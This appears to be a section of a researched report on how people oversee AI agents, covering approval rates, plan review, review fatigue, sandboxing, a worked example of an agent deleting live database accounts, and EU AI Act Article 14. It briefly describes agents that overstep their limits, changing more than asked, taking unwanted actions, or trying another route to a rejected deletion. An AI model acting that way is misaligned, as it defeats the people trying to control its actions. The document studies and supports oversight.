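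### When people interrupt

Experienced users of Claude Code approve less and interrupt more, according to Anthropic's usage data. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but someone asked to approve each step can say no, and so rarely needs to interrupt. The figures also leave out errors that nobody interrupted, as do the records of takeovers on public roads.

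People mostly step in because the work is going in the wrong direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

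The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Answering a question is easier than noticing a fault, but an agent that misunderstands the task without recognizing its own uncertainty won't ask.

### Does it help to show a plan first?

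Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. They seem to engage more with plans, although a rejection may only mean that they prefer a different approach.

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, 12 people each ran three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and collecting recipes. They often edited the agent's plan to add their own preferences, and several said the agent followed it faithfully. Everyone had the plan editor, so the study can't show whether it improved the results.

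The researchers also replaced the user with a language model that had extra information about each task. With this simulated user, the agent completed 51.9% of tasks instead of 30.3%, though it asked for help on only 10% of them. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered questions and sometimes supplied the final answer, so the plan was only part of the help. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones.

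*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In this experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that made mistakes while shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. They checked its work either only at the end or also at points along the way. A mathematical model chose these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work.

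The reasoning is easy to follow with a task of 12 steps that take 10 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 3 to 12:

10 steps × 10 s = 100 seconds

With a check after step 4, the agent has to redo only two steps, which takes 20 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 11, that check finds nothing and wastes time.

The results followed this pattern. Checks along the way cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and lengthened it by 4.5% when it came late. This indirectly supports reviewing the plan, since a misunderstanding there comes before any other mistake. The simulated agent got only 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, so a more reliable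 agent would need fewer checks.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan can't catch an error in the exact values that the agent later gives to a command. To find out what plan review achieves, researchers would have to show the plan to only some users and score the plan and its execution separately. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) already scores them separately.

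In three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's work afterwards missed errors in long records of its steps, and summaries of those steps could hide errors. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

### How much time approvals take

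Suppose that one person's agents send 60 requests an hour, and each takes 20 seconds to judge:

60 × 20 s = 1,200 s = 20 minutes

The person spends a third of every hour on approvals, plus the time needed to return to other work after each one. At this rate, every extra second per request adds a minute per hour. With the median times from Hossain and colleagues, approvals would take about 16 minutes an hour with a short description and about 33 with the statement of consequences, the design with the better decisions.

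The time each request takes to judge also limits how many agents one person can supervise. At 33.2 seconds each, a person can judge at most about 108 requests an hour (3,600 / 33.2). Twelve agents that each send ten requests an hour would produce 120, so the queue would keep growing.

The better remedy is to send fewer requests, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its mistakes can't affect anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. Sixty requests would become about ten, which would take about 5 minutes even at 33.2 seconds each. If one request in 1,000 had been dangerous and the sandbox removed only harmless ones, about one in 160 would be dangerous, which might make people more alert.

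Fewer requests may not lead to better decisions. They didn't in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

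The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

A system also should not turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule on its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

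### An agent about to change a live database

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to remove accounts that nobody uses. The agent takes this to mean accounts with no order since December 2023 and prepares a command that would delete 48,210 of the shop's 312,000 accounts. But 1,904 of the accounts it would delete belong to customers who pay for a monthly subscription and never place separate orders.

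*What to show.* The command itself would look correct to most developers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, criticizes approval requests for showing commands instead of their effects. Here the request should show the effects on the data:

| Line in the request | What the developer can check |
|---|---|
| "You asked: remove accounts nobody uses." | Whether the action fits the instruction |
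| "Delete 48,210 of 312,000 accounts: no order since December 2023." | Whether the rule and the scale make sense |
| "1,904 have a paid subscription." | Whether the rule catches the wrong people |
| "No undo. Restoring the backup would lose 6 hours of orders." | What a mistake would cost |

Ordinary software should count the affected accounts and any records that depend on them, because the agent might repeat its misunderstanding if it described its own action.

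The developer also needs more choices than "Yes" and "No". Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. "Keep subscribers" and "Don't delete anything" would lead the agent to take different next steps, while a plain "No" might make it try another way of deleting the same accounts.

*How much to show.* The four lines have 32 words and take about 8 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier. They can link to the full command, a sample of the accounts and the log. The agent can wait, so the developer has time to check thoroughly. If a check takes a minute and repairing a wrong deletion would take 100 hours, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the deletion is wrong is above 1 in 6,000.

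*When to stop and ask.* While planning, the agent should ask what "nobody uses" means rather than guess. It can then read the data and test the command on a copy without asking, but it has to stop before the first change to the live database. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a check-in for critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

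The agent should have no permission to delete anything until the developer approves. The software developer Willison (2026) argues for this kind of limit more generally, because even the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The shop could also make the action reversible by closing the accounts now and deleting them after 30 days. A subscriber who complains within that time would get the account back.

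Pausing halfway through a set of changes can be worse than not pausing. If the agent pauses after deleting some customers' addresses but not their accounts, the shop may stop working. Databases can group changes into a *transaction*, in which either all the changes take effect or none do, so the agent should ask before a transaction rather than during one.

If the developer is away, the agent can send a message to their phone, such as "Account deletion is waiting for you. Nothing will change until you answer." The alert only has to bring the developer back, and the approval button should be on the screen that shows all four lines. If nobody answers, the agent should leave the accounts alone and continue with work that doesn't depend on them. If the deletion has a deadline, the agent can send the message to a second person with the authority to decide.

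A request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday may wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Some customers will have placed orders by then, so the software has to count again and show any change before it accepts an approval. The developer will also have forgotten the details. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, most participants understood the red dot that marked a task waiting for them, but some found it hard to tell what the agent had done in the meantime. Two suggested a summary of each task's current state.

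Waiting can be unsafe. If a fault is corrupting orders every minute, the agent has limited time to repair it, and the operator should get a phone call.

### Which lessons from vehicles carry over

| Lesson from cars and aircraft | Tested on AI agents? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People miss rare errors by a system that is usually right | Yes | 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command |
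| More information takes longer to judge | Yes | 16.3 seconds with a short description, 33 to 39 with the full facts |
| The right facts help people veto wrong proposals | Partly | Fewer wrong approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
| Operators do better if the system involves them early | Partly | Time savings for early mistakes in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues |
| Separate displays divide attention | Observed | Users had to follow a written plan and live actions side by side |
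| Skills fade when the machine does the work | Analogy | Arguments, but no test of a later takeover |
| Tones, vibration and two-stage warnings speed up a response | Analogy | Tests in vehicles only |
| Feeling in control helps people take over | Analogy | Unproven in vehicles too |

The observation about displays comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people overseeing agents that operate web pages. That observation resembles the problem with the separate displays in the nuclear control room.

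Fading skill seems the most important analogy to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to a new kind of work. A test could have some developers write code themselves one day a week while others only supervise. After several months, both groups would repair a system without the agent's help.

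### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, so an agent that ranks applicants would be covered. The shop's agent probably wouldn't be, because writing code doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

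- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

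The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But testers approved so many dangerous commands that a provider that only adds an approval button would have trouble showing that people can notice malfunctions. A stop button that leaves a change to the database half finished wouldn't meet the requirement of a safe state.

These obligations don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 14 until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and until August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products. The delay should give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need for turning the legal requirements into working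 procedures (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).
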